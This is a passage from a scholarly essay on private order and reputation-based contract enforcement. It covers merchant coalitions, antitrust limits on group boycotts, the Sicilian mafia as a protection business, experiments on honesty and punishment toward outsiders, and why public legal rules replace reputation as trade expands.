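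A study of an Indian bazaar raises a different doubt about ostracism as the explanation. For *Community Membership and Reciprocity in Lending*, Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman (2021) interviewed 503 traders at Iewduh, a large market in the north-eastern state of Meghalaya. They defined community by language, culture and place of origin. Wholesalers were 11.5 per cent more likely to give credit to retailers from their own community and lent them 8 per cent more. These retailers also defaulted less.

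Wholesalers were more lenient with defaulters from their own community, and more likely to repossess an outsider's goods or refuse him future credit. They also did not spread news of defaults within the community. Neither finding is what one would expect if fear of punishment kept retailers honest. Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman think that lending within the community works as a kind of insurance, in which traders help one another because they expect help in a bad year. Wholesalers without a stable source of income, who most needed such help, gave 17 per cent more credit to retailers from their own community.

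On this explanation, a retailer from another community may get less credit even if everybody knows he is honest, because he is not part of the insurance arrangement. Better information about his record would then do little to help him.

### The antitrust problem

A group can use its power to exclude cheats against competitors as well. A dealer who would pay a $50,000 award to avoid expulsion would also keep to a fixed price that costs him $50,000 in lost sales. The De Beers cartel, which controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's rough diamonds around 1990, used a similar threat. It offered selected dealers boxes of stones at non-negotiable prices and did not invite back anyone who refused.

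American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include collective refusals to deal. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled against retail lumber dealers who had circulated lists of wholesalers selling directly to the public, so that other retailers would stop buying from them. In 1925 it allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about customers who were behind with their payments, because each manufacturer decided for itself whether to give credit. Merchants in Greif's model also decide for themselves, since they would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. A club that votes to expel a member runs a greater legal risk, because its members act together.

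In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group of office-supply retailers had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member from their joint buying organization. It reserved the harshest treatment for groups with market power or exclusive control of something rivals need to compete. This is awkward for an effective private order, because expulsion deters cheating best when a member cannot earn a living elsewhere, which is also when it does most harm to competition.

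The reason for an expulsion therefore matters, but an outsider may be unable to discover it. The diamond arbitrators did not explain their decisions, so the club could have expelled a dealer for undercutting other members while saying he had cheated. The cotton tribunals wrote opinions but did not publish them for outsiders.

### Newcomers and bystanders

The diamond club used refusal to deal against people who had cheated nobody. After the Second World War it refused to deal with Germans, which led to an antitrust suit in 1951. The club then added a rule warning its members against restraining trade. The history makes the refusal easy to understand, but the case shows that a group can use the same sanction against a whole nationality.

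Most exclusion was less deliberate. Richman argues that because courts cannot recover a diamond that a thief has taken abroad, dealers give credit mainly to people they know through family or ethnic ties. This keeps out newcomers who might offer lower prices or new ideas. Family also mattered within ethnic groups. One Indian dealer said he had remained a small exporter because he had no brother to send to Antwerp.

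The trade also harmed people who never bought or sold a diamond. Dealers bought stones from warlords in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone, and mixed them with others in Antwerp. The buyers could deal honestly with the warlords and still help to pay for their wars. The victims of those wars did not trade with the dealers, so they could not punish them by withdrawing business. According to Richman, the industry ignored the problem for decades and acted only when campaigners threatened to put customers off diamonds. In 2002 it accepted the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify the origin of rough stones.

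### Networks that use more law

In *Do Networks Govern Contracts?*, Jennejohn (2022) studied more than fifteen years of research agreements between companies that develop new drugs together, and interviewed lawyers and managers. He found that as companies became better connected, they relied more on formal contracts. This suggests that reputation does not simply replace law, since better-connected companies would then need fewer formal contracts.

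He explains this by pointing out that a network can spread trade secrets as well as news of cheating. iBio, a small company, spent ten years developing vaccines with Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Fraunhofer then used some of the technology they had developed together in work with one of iBio's competitors. iBio sued in Delaware for breach of contract instead of trying to damage Fraunhofer's reputation.

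Dense networks lead to more reliance on law in some markets and less in others. Bernstein (2016), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, found that manufacturers in the American Midwest and their suppliers relied very little on the legal system, largely because the firms in their market were so closely connected. The difference may depend on the kind of harm a partner can do. A manufacturer that receives bad parts can buy the next batch elsewhere, and the supplier loses the orders. If a company's technology leaks to a competitor, withholding orders from whoever leaked it does not undo the damage, and the competitor has little reason to join a boycott because it gained from the leak.

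## The Sicilian mafia as private protection that harms outsiders

Few people in nineteenth-century Sicily trusted the courts to enforce a deal, and some paid a mafioso to see that it went through. The sociologist Gambetta (2020), in *La mafia siciliana*, argues that selling such protection is the mafia's main business. Mafiosi enforce agreements, settle disputes and keep competitors away from their clients. He describes the Sicilian mafia as a federation of independent "families" that share a reputation for protection, much as firms might share a trademark.

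Gambetta's *Mafia* (2000) traces the protection business to centuries of foreign rule, which left Sicilians unable to rely on the law. Since nobody expected a court to punish cheats, people avoided dealing with anyone outside a small circle. This distrust produced a mafia only where ambitious men also had something to gain, as in Palermo or on the estates of absentee landlords, and not in the poorest farming districts. Many mafiosi began with violent acts and afterwards lived off the reputation they had earned. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who wrote a study of Sicily in 1876, observed that their fame was enough to sustain them.

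### What a protector gains from other people's losses

A cattle breeder told Gambetta that when a butcher came to buy an animal, each wanted to cheat the other, the breeder over its quality and the butcher over payment, so both paid a third man, Peppe. Dixit (2001) retells the story in *On Modes of Economic Governance* and reports that Peppe took 2 per cent for information, and more when he guaranteed the deal.

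Dixit's model shows why such a man would not protect everybody. Suppose that a breeder makes 10 lire from an honest deal, 2 if both sides cheat, and 14 if only he cheats. Without Peppe both sides cheat, so his protection is worth 8 lire a deal. He cannot charge the whole 8, because a client with nothing to gain by staying would pay once, cheat and leave. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fee of F, staying honest is worth 10(10 − F). Cheating is worth 14 − F now and 18 later, from deals in which both sides cheat. Peppe can therefore charge up to about 7.56 lire. (This leaves out the few traders in Dixit's model who always cheat, and assumes that Peppe stays in business.)

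If butchers also dealt honestly with breeders who had not paid Peppe for protection, those breeders would make 10 lire anyway and Peppe would have no clients. In the model he therefore ignores frauds against non-clients, and even instructs his honest clients to cheat them.

Gambetta quotes a Neapolitan coachman who complained in 1863 that he had bought a bad horse because his protector was in jail. The protector belonged to the camorra, Naples's counterpart to the mafia. He used to watch over the horse market and take a tip from both buyers and sellers. A year earlier, he had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one.

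Gambetta suggests that the person who bought the blind horse may have been an occasional customer who was not worth protecting, or that the camorrista may have wanted to remind everyone what happened to people without protection. One anecdote is not enough to tell which, but the buyer lost either way. Gambetta adds that a protector who vouched for every seller would have trouble collecting his fees and checking all the horses. Buyers might also come to think the sellers were honest even without him, and stop relying on him. So he vouches for only a few, which gives the other sellers a reason to find their own protectors rather than sell better horses.

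Gambetta concludes that protectors gain from distrust, but Dixit finds that they gain only up to a point. If a protector might die or go to jail, a client can cheat and hope that the record of the fraud is lost with the protector. Cheating is less tempting if other people might also hear of it, so the protector can charge more. But if news of cheating spreads well enough, traders can manage without him.

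### How protecting one landowner harms the next

The mafia's early clients included landowners. Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812, and by 1860 the number of large landowners had grown from about 2,000 to 20,000. Most of them lived in towns, while bandits stole cattle from the empty countryside. The whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. The barons' former armed guards could now work for anyone who paid them.

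*Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera 2002) starts from the idea that a guard on one estate sends thieves to the next, as a car alarm sends them to another car. If an area's land yields 1,000 lire a year, divided equally among its owners, and the mafia can protect at most 80 per cent of this, thieves will take the other 200 lire. They go first to owners without protection, who lose everything.

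Suppose ten owners have 100 lire each. If all have protection, each expects to lose 20 lire to thieves and keep 80. If one goes without, thieves take his 100 lire and a total of only 100 from the other nine. Together, the nine are then 80 lire better off, so they would pay the mafia up to 80 to leave him out. To get protection, he has to match their offer, which takes all 80 lire he would expect to keep. Every other owner is in the same position.

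In general, let y be one owner's income, n the number of owners and π the share of income that the mafia can protect. Each owner pays (n − 1)(1 − π)y if n is below 1/(1 − π), and πy otherwise.

| Owners | Each pays | Mafia receives | Owners keep in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 133 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 0 |

The land and the thieves are the same in every row, but the mafia earns more as more owners compete for its protection, until it takes everything the thieves leave.

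In this basic version the owners would do no better without the mafia, because thieves take everything from anyone who lacks protection. Bandiera notes that the results are similar if thieves would take less when nobody has protection. If they would take half, for example, ten owners would keep 500 lire between them without the mafia but keep nothing with it. None of them can gain by refusing to pay while the others pay, because the thieves would come to him. Two owners, who keep 600 lire with the mafia, are better off paying.

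The mafia also has a reason to let some theft continue. If it could stop all theft, no owner would gain from a neighbour being denied protection, and owners would stop bidding. Bandiera calculates that the mafia does best by protecting a share (n − 1)/n of all income, where n is the number of owners, or 90 per cent with ten owners, and that it might even commission some thefts itself.

### The evidence from seventy towns

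Bandiera tested the prediction about divided land on 70 towns in western Sicily, using a parliamentary survey of 1881 in which mayors described the size of landholdings and prosecutors described the mafia. She scored the prosecutors' answers from 0 to 3. Favara scored 3 because its prosecutor wrote that the mafia ruled there like a king.

| Mafia activity | Towns with mostly small or medium holdings | Towns with mostly large holdings |
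|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 9 |
| Limited | 5 | 3 |
| Medium | 17 | 3 |
| Strong | 11 | 0 |

The average score was 1.31 where land was divided and 0.60 where it was not. This difference of 0.71 (standard error 0.26) is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between provinces, towns with divided land were 29 percentage points more likely to have any mafia activity.

The link exists, but differences in landholding account for only 6 per cent of the variation in the scores, and 22 of the 55 towns with divided land reported no mafia at all. When Bandiera allowed for vineyards, which were worth more to thieves than grain, the difference fell to 0.59 and became harder to distinguish from chance. She acknowledges that large landowners may have lobbied successfully for better policing, which would produce the same pattern without any competition for protection. Because nobody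 recorded the mafia's profits or where thieves went, the survey cannot show directly that protecting one estate harmed its neighbours.

### Sulphur, peasant unrest and the cost to Sicily

Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2012), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, link the mafia's origins to sulphur, Sicily's most valuable export. They compared early reports of the mafia with the location of sulphur reserves and found more mafia in municipalities that had them. Marciante (2023), in *When Nation Building Goes South*, links the mafia's origins instead to the state, finding that the mafia was more likely to develop in towns that suffered in an 1863 campaign against draft evaders. Sulphur owners and draft evaders could both have wanted protection, so these explanations are compatible with each other and with Bandiera's.

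Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca (2020), in *Weak States*, explain how the mafia later spread across rural Sicily. In 1893 a severe drought cut grain harvests by about half. Peasants joined the Fasci, a socialist movement that demanded better pay, longer leases and land. By the end of the year the movement had 177 organizations in 161 municipalities. The government was slow to act against it, so landowners and estate managers turned to the mafia. Mafiosi had attacked peasants even before the drought. In January 1893 they started shooting at a rally for land redistribution in Caltavuturo. Soldiers then fired into the crowd, and eleven peasants died.

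Acemoglu and colleagues found that, among 333 municipalities, those with less rain in the spring of 1893 were more likely to have a peasant Fascio. They also had more mafia activity in 1900, according to a map by Antonino Cutrera, a police inspector who rated the activity in each municipality from none to major. The pattern held after allowing for earlier mafia activity, sulphur mines and citrus groves, and it did not appear for rainfall in other years. The drought could also have helped the mafia by driving hungry peasants to steal and landowners to hire guards. But the shootings at peasant rallies are direct evidence that mafiosi fought the movement.

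The drought also makes it possible to estimate how much the mafia harmed Sicily. Acemoglu and colleagues compared the later fortunes of towns where the drought had brought in more mafia with those of towns it had not affected. They used the drought because mafiosi may have chosen places that were already richer or poorer, which would make a simple comparison of towns misleading. The estimated losses in literacy and public services in the early twentieth century are large. The loss in literacy was serious because only 48 per cent of people over the age of six could read in the average municipality in 1921. The effects in the 1960s to 1980s were weaker and often hard to distinguish from chance, except that votes remained concentrated on fewer parties.

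This method would attribute to the mafia any lasting damage done by the drought itself. Such damage seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since rainfall in other years had no similar effects. In 2015 income per head was €17,100 in Sicily and €27,000 in Italy as a whole. The mafia cannot account for all of Sicily's poverty, because the island was already behind in 1862, when it had 222 metres of road per thousand inhabitants and Italy had 580.

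### Extortion or a service

Many people think mafia "protection" is just extortion, and there is evidence for this view. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a man from the province of Trapani, who said that farmers could not work their land because the mafia stole their animals or burned their harvests when they refused to pay. Bandiera cites an estate manager whose farm suffered no more robberies after it hired a mafioso, although the mafioso rarely inspected it. Thieves may have feared his reputation, but the robberies would also have stopped if he had been responsible for them.

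Gambetta accepts that mafiosi overcharge, provide poor service and force some people to become clients, but he argues that clients get more than freedom from attack. They may resent the protection, he says, but they seldom consider it useless and often seek it out. The coachman's case supports this, since a man who had paid only out of fear would have been glad to see his protector in jail.

The studies of towns are less helpful for distinguishing protection from extortion. Small landowners may have competed for protection, as Bandiera argues, or they may simply have been easier to threaten than a baron with his own guards. The evidence on sulphur is ambiguous too, because Buonanno and colleagues (2015) expect a rise in a resource's value to increase both the demand for protection and the opportunities for extortion. The landowners who used mafiosi against the Fasci are better evidence of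 a service, because the mafia had not invented the threat they faced from the peasants' demands.

Bandiera thinks the mafia gained power by protecting the upper classes and then used that power to extort money. Protection can harm society even without extortion. Gambetta argues that it encourages clients to cheat everyone except other clients and gives people less reason to find cheaper ways of cooperating. A landowner may lose his cattle, for example, because his neighbour bought protection.

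### How the mafia differs from a merchant coalition

A mafia and Greif's merchant coalition both depend on reputation, though a merchant needs to be known for honesty and a mafioso for violence. Both have closed memberships, but the coalition protects its own members, whereas mafiosi sell protection to people who never join. A butcher could buy protection from a mafioso such as Peppe, while a stranger could not get it from the coalition. *Institutional Mistrust, Instrumental Trust, and the Privatization of Law* describes the mafia's unwritten rules as favouring its affiliates and outside backers, leaving everyone else with unequal access to economic opportunities.

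Trading coalitions and the mafia both protect some people and not others, but for different reasons. A coalition may ignore a cheated outsider because it cannot check his story, so better evidence could help him. A mafioso like Peppe would lose his income if he protected people for nothing, so evidence would not help an outsider who hadn't paid him.

The outsider's ability to walk away matters even more. A merchant who distrusted the coalition's members could keep his flax at home and lose only the profit he might have made, but a landowner could not move his fields away from thieves. He could not easily choose another protector either, because rival mafia groups usually settled territorial disputes by violence rather than by offering lower prices. Franchetti thought that people who wanted nothing to do with the mafia had to emigrate or avoid attention. Gambetta points out that those who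 left made the mafia stronger, because fewer opponents remained.

Merchant groups could also harm people who could not escape them. Mafiosi were enforcing a cartel for millers near Palermo by 1876, and merchant guilds had long run monopolies. The Norwegians who went hungry during the German grain embargo could not escape it, just as the peasants of Caltavuturo could not escape the mafia.

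## Experiments and surveys on honesty towards strangers

Greif's merchants and Gambetta's mafiosi ignore outsiders for practical reasons. But some people keep their word to strangers, or stand up for them, even when it leaves them worse off. If many merchants behaved like this, an outsider would have been safer than the models imply. If merchants felt obligations only to their own people, even good evidence of a fraud might not have helped him.

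Economists call honesty owed only to one's own group "limited morality" and honesty owed to everyone "generalized morality". The distinction goes back to the American political scientist Edward Banfield, who studied a poor village in southern Italy in the 1950s. In *The Moral Basis of a Backward Society* (1958), he concluded that the villagers pursued only the short-run advantage of their immediate families and assumed that everyone else did the same. In the 1990s the economist Jean-Philippe Platteau argued that trade among strangers needs generalized morality, because neither courts nor reputation can catch every fraud.

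Guido Tabellini turned the idea into a model in *The Scope of Cooperation* (2008). People in the model get some satisfaction from acting honestly, but less when the other person is more distant. Suppose that a merchant can gain 3 dinars by cheating, and that being honest with his closest associate is worth 10 dinars to him. If this value halves with each step of distance, it is 5 at one step and 2.5 at two, so he cheats anyone more than one step away. If it falls by only a tenth with each step, he is honest with people up to eleven steps away. In both cases, he would cheat even his closest associate if he could gain more than 10 dinars by it.

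### Whether bystanders defend an outsider

In 2006, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published the experiment closest to the merchants' situation. They ran it in Papua New Guinea with members of two clans, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The two groups were not hostile to each other, according to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a science blogger's account of the results.

One player, the giver, received 10 kina, a good day's wage, and decided how much of it to hand to a recipient, who had no say. A bystander with 5 kina could spend 1 or 2 of them to fine the giver, and the giver lost 3 kina for each one spent. Bystanders chose a fine for every possible gift before they learned the actual one. The players knew one another's clans but not their names.

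A giver who kept all 10 kina and paid the full fine of 6 ended up with 4, less than the 5 he would have had after an equal split. A fine of 3 left him with 7, so keeping everything was unprofitable only if a bystander paid the full 2 kina to punish him.

| Whose clan the bystander belonged to | How heavily bystanders fined stingy givers |
|---|---|
| The recipient's only | Most heavily |
| Both the giver's and the recipient's | Heavily |
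| The giver's only | Much less |
| Neither's (giver and recipient were from the same clan) | Much less |

An outsider cheated by a coalition member is in the position of the recipient in the third row, because the people who could punish the cheat belong to the cheat's group. Bystanders in that row fined givers, and fined them more for smaller gifts, but they protected recipients from their own clan far better. Givers expected this and were less likely to share equally when the bystander came from the giver's clan.

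Bernhard and colleagues estimated how much givers would have given without any threat of a fine. They attributed 57 per cent of the average gift to free choice within a clan but only 20 per cent between clans, so most of what outsiders received depended on the fear of punishment. The estimate comes from comparing givers who expected different fines, and generous people may have expected others to care more about fairness.

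These results bear on Greif's argument that a coalition ignores outsiders partly because it cannot check their stories. In Papua New Guinea the bystander knew exactly what the giver had done, but still did less for an outsider. Better evidence would therefore have removed only part of the outsider's disadvantage.

The experiment differs from trade in two ways, however. The bystanders had to pay to punish, whereas a merchant in Greif's model saves money by avoiding a known cheat. The giver also broke no promise, and people may feel no duty to share a windfall with another clan but still disapprove of robbing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom people feel responsible for than about how much fraud they would tolerate.

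Fehr told Science Update, a radio programme, that the same tendency probably exists in modern societies. The experiment covered only two clans, so evidence for that has to come from studies of other groups.

### Punishment in randomly formed groups and in real disputes

The clans had a long shared history, which might explain the bystanders' loyalty. Researchers can remove such history by dividing strangers into groups at random, as Butler, Conzo and Leroch (2014) did in *Social Identity and Punishment* with 100 people in Rome, mostly students. They asked bystanders how much it would be worth to them to impose a small, fixed fine on someone who had treated another player unfairly. The fine was too small to restore fairness or make selfishness unprofitable, so the answers mainly reflected how wrong the bystanders thought the act was.

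Bystanders valued the fine more when an outsider had wronged a member of their group than when a fellow member had done so. They also put a higher value on punishing outsiders in general. Another 96 people, who played without groups, valued punishment about as much as people in the other sessions did when everyone involved was from their own group. Butler and colleagues conclude that people treat others as insiders until someone divides them into groups. This is encouraging for strangers, but most of the players were students from two universities in the same city and may have felt they had a lot in common, whereas a Latin merchant in Alexandria would have been easy to recognize as a foreigner.

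The evidence on victims is less consistent. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Goette and others in which the victim's group affected punishment when the groups were real but not when the experimenters had formed them at random. Goette and his co-authors suggested that people feel empathy for fellow members only after forming social ties. If so, trading communities whose members intermarried and prayed together should resemble the clans more than the random groups.

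A group might still punish its own members for harming outsiders, to avoid a wider conflict. Butler and colleagues cite a model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin in which two groups keep the peace this way. Each ignores offences by the other's members because it trusts the other group to punish them. In a harsher version, each group retaliates against any member of the other, as towns did under collective liability. The clans in Papua New Guinea showed little sign of policing themselves, since bystanders were lenient with their own people. But they played only once and anonymously, so they had no future conflict to avoid.

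Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested 1,762 people in 15 societies on five continents. In every society they found people who would pay to punish unfairness, though people were much more willing to do so in some societies than in others.

It is less certain that bystanders punish offenders in real disputes. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reviews two detailed sets of cases. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, Wiessner analysed 333 customary court cases and found that third parties often played important roles, mainly in repairing relationships. Among the Mentawai of Indonesia, Singh and Garfield examined 444 offences and found no evidence that third parties punished anyone. Victims or their side usually demanded the penalty, and others helped to mediate. The Maghribi letters look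 similar, because in the disputed cases a powerful man with a grievance usually drove the punishment. An outsider with no such man on his side could have found nobody willing to punish the offender, even if many people were willing to mediate.

### Lost wallets

A group's treatment of cheats matters less if most people would not cheat a stranger anyway. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested people's honesty towards strangers by handing in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each one to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and left. The wallet was a clear card case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45 at local prices.

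Staff contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Wallets with money were reported more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested a larger sum. They asked members of the public and leading economists to predict the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's forecast for the United States | Economists' forecast for the United States |
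|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Fear of being caught does not seem to explain why staff were more likely to report wallets with more money, since cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference to this effect. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back more than 98 per cent of the money, so staff were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash. Cohn and colleagues think that staff cared about the owner and did not want to see themselves as thieves. Staff were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which was useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

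This is good evidence against the assumption that people rob a stranger whenever they can get away with it, but it does not mean that a merchant could trust a stranger with his cargo. About half the owners heard nothing, and $94 is much less than an overseas agent could gain by misreporting the price of one bale of flax. Misreporting a price is also easier to excuse than keeping a wallet that clearly belongs to someone else, because an agent who reports a slightly low price can tell himself that the flax was poor or that he deserved more for his trouble. If people avoid theft mainly because they do not want to feel like thieves, they may be much less careful about the small frauds that made Francis Newton rich.

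The setting may also have made people look more honest than they are. Scientific American notes that the study cannot show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street, and for some of the employees, handling lost property may have been part of the job. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistant set an example by handing the wallet in. That example could have raised reporting rates overall, but the assistant behaved the same way whether or not the wallet held money, so it does not easily explain why more money made people more honest.

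The comparison between countries is less reliable because the researchers counted only emails. Average reporting rates ran from 14 to 76 per cent and were higher in countries whose values stress moral duties beyond one's own group. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, which had one of the lowest rates, and also went back to collect the wallets. Many employees who had sent no email had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Some of the apparent dishonesty therefore reflected a different idea of what an honest person should do with lost property.

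Every wallet's owner also appeared to be a local resident with a common local name. The results show how people treat strangers from their own country, but not whether they would have done less for a foreigner.

### Exchange with foreigners and other clans

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 participants each make twelve decisions in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each decision involved a different partner, and the partner's nationality varied. A participant had 10 units of money and could give any number of them to the partner, who received double that amount. The partner had the same choice.

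On average, people gave about 4 of the 10 units. They gave slightly more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality, by 0.22 standard deviations. The difference was reliably above zero in 39 of the 42 nations and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Romano and colleagues attribute it to favouring compatriots, not to wanting to harm foreigners, although their game gave people no way to pay to hurt anyone.

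Most participants made these choices without real money at stake. To check whether this mattered, the researchers paid a random half of the participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and found no reliable difference in generosity or bias. The sums were still small, since 10 units stood for 25 minutes of average pay.

Reputation did not seem to cause the bias. In half of the decisions, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. They gave somewhat more in those decisions, to foreigners and compatriots alike, and the gap did not change. A merchant who cares about his reputation might likewise treat outsiders better if everyone can see what he does. But publishing choices under a pseudonym threatens a participant's reputation much less than a letter to Nahray would have threatened a merchant's.

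People also expected more from compatriots, and those who expected more tended to favour compatriots more. These expectations can reinforce themselves, because a merchant who expects outsiders to be less generous gives them less, which confirms what they expect of him.

The bias was much larger in a game that resembled trade more closely. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) had members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups in Papua New Guinea play in pairs. The first player could send money to the second, who received double and could then send back money that also doubled. The odds that the first player would send a larger amount were about six times higher if the partner came from the same group. For the same amount received, the odds that the second player would send back more were nearly five times higher if the two shared a group.

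Second players gave more to partners who had given more, even when the partner came from another group. But they tended to give insiders more than they had received and outsiders less. For example, a player who received 4 kina might give 5 to an insider but 3 to an outsider. If both sides kept doing this, an exchange between groups that began generously would soon shrink to very little.

Efferson and colleagues used computer simulations to study how such habits could have evolved. Neither repeated dealings within groups nor competition between groups reliably sustained cooperation alone. Together they often did, and produced generosity to insiders and grudging exchange with outsiders, as in the experiment. The simulations show that a history of both could explain the pattern, but not that this history happened. The experiment is not an independent replication of the earlier one, since Bernhard,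 Fischbacher and Fehr worked on both and the Ngenika took part in both.

### Tight kinship and distrust of strangers

*Kinship Systems, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Culture* (Enke, 2018) examines whether closer groups favour their own members more, using a measure of how tightly a society's families were bound together before industrialization. The measure is based on the Ethnographic Atlas, a collection of anthropologists' descriptions of 1,311 societies. A society scores higher if people lived in extended families, stayed with parents after marriage, married cousins, practised polygamy, traced descent through lineages or lived in clans.

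Enke finds that people whose ancestors had tight kinship trust neighbours more but strangers and foreigners less. In their countries, relatives of the people in charge hold a larger share of management jobs. Students there cooperate less in games with people they do not know, and cheat more in games that pay according to a die roll only they can see. People with tight-kinship ancestors are also more inclined to take revenge for wrongs done to themselves, relative to punishing wrongs done to others. These findings fit well with both the idea of limited morality and Greif's contrast between collectivist and individualist societies.

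Countries with tight and loose kinship also differ in other ways, such as wealth and the quality of their courts, so Enke also compares children of immigrants within the same European country, who live under the same laws. Those whose ancestors had tight kinship still trust people in general less. A measure of the ancestral societies' political development predicts trust and cooperation only weakly, so the kinship results do not merely reflect old institutions. These comparisons address the most obvious objections, but immigrant parents also pass on religion, wealth and experiences of bad government, and Enke explicitly avoids claiming that kinship causes the differences. The published article, *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), adds a simple model of how morality might regulate economic behaviour.

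Critics have long doubted the Atlas, which reduces each society to a few codes, often based on one visitor's account. *Tabulated Nonsense?* (Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich, 2021) tested it by comparing the codes with what the descendants of these societies say about their families today. The two agreed often enough to suggest the Atlas contains real information, though customs can change a great deal in a century.

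A student who lies about a die roll takes money from a researcher, who is an outsider, and nobody tested whether the student would have been more honest with a relative. The games therefore show less honesty towards outsiders without showing a larger gap between honesty towards insiders and honesty towards outsiders. Evidence for that gap comes mainly from surveys and hiring practices.

Romano and colleagues measured a gap between how people treated compatriots and foreigners, but detected no link between its size and either a country's rule of law or the intensity of its kinship norms. The kinship result counts against the view that tight kinship makes people hostile to all outsiders, but the study treated all compatriots as insiders. To someone who trusts only his relatives, a compatriot he has never met may be almost as much of an outsider as a foreigner. A better test would compare how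 people treat relatives, unrelated compatriots and foreigners in the same game.

None of this work isolates the effect of belonging to a trading group. The Sephardim of Livorno show that tight kinship does not prevent trade with outsiders if merchants have enough to gain from it.

### Markets and fairness to strangers

People who trade for a living deal with strangers more than most people do, and several studies suggest that they also treat strangers more fairly. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues measured dependence on markets in 15 populations by the share of their food that people bought. Those who bought a larger share offered more to anonymous partners in economic games. However, the partners came from the players' own communities, so the games tested fairness to an unidentified neighbour more than to an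 outsider.

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) reports experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland. Participants could break a rule to gain money at someone else's expense. When the victim was an anonymous stranger, people who took part in the market economy broke the rule less often than people who did not. Market participants treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while people outside the market economy were more honest with fellow villagers than with strangers. Because both groups lived in the same villages, differences between villages cannot explain the result.

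Romano and colleagues similarly found that people in nations where it was easier to form new relationships gave more to partners of every nationality. This openness to strangers was not linked to a smaller preference for compatriots, so a society can become more generous to outsiders and still favour its own members.

Honest people may simply be more willing to enter markets, or more successful there. But if trading does teach people to treat strangers fairly, it should have affected the merchants of Fustat more than almost anyone else of their time. Clans in Papua New Guinea would then be a poor guide to how such merchants felt about outsiders, and the merchants' reluctance to employ Muslims abroad would be due more to the difficulty of checking on them than to limited morality. The merchants' easy cooperation with Muslims within Fustat also supports this explanation.

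## Why reputation gives way to public rules as trade grows

Traders may learn to treat strangers fairly, but strangers are still harder to check on than neighbours, and a growing market brings in more strangers. The economists Dixit and John Shuhe Li explain why reputation may then no longer be enough. Raja Kali, also an economist, explains how a network that relies on reputation can harm the market around it.

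### Honesty among near neighbours

Dixit's model in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) places traders around a circle, where distance can represent geographic distance or social and economic differences. Traders meet near neighbours more often but gain more from dealing with distant partners. Each trader deals with one partner and then with another. If he cheats the first, the news is less likely to reach people further from the victim.

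A trader who cheats a neighbour will probably deal next with somebody who has heard about it, but a distant victim complains mostly to people the cheat seldom meets. Reputation alone therefore keeps two traders honest only if they are close enough for news of cheating to reach the cheat's next partners, and this is true of all traders only when the trading world is small.

Past a critical size, growth usually shrinks the distance over which traders stay honest, as well as adding distant people whom nobody can trust, as Dixit (2007) explains in *Economic Governance 2*. In a larger world, some of a cheat's future partners won't hear what he did, so he loses less by cheating. He also has more valuable distant trade to lose, which discourages cheating, but in Dixit's calculations the first effect is stronger for plausible values.

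Dixit then adds courts that make everyone honest, at a fixed cost per trader. The invented figures below illustrate his result, assuming courts cost each trader 9 dinars a year.

| Trading world | Yearly earnings with reputation alone | Yearly earnings with courts, after paying for them |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 |
| Large | 5 | 9 |

The medium world is too big for reputation to work well and too small to justify courts, so its traders do worst. Traders in the large world are right to pay for courts but still earn less than traders in the small world. If courts cost only 5, they would earn 13, more than anyone in the small world.

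### Cheap ties and expensive rules

Dixit compares worlds of different sizes but does not model how one turns into another. Li (2003) says more about this change in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance*. He contrasts relation-based governance, in which personal ties secure agreements, with rule-based governance, in which public law secures them and is open to strangers too.

Personal ties are easy to start, but a merchant has to test and watch every partner himself. He begins with his brothers, moves on to cousins and people from his home town, and ends with strangers, who are the hardest to check. Public rules are expensive to set up because a country needs legislators, judges and police, as well as accountants and auditors whose records a judge can use to establish what happened. Once these are in place, enforcing one more contract costs almost nothing.

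Suppose that ties to n partners cost n²/2 and public rules cost 1,000 + n. With 10 partners, ties cost 50 and rules cost 1,010. Rules become cheaper at 46 partners. With 100, ties cost 5,000 and rules cost 1,100.

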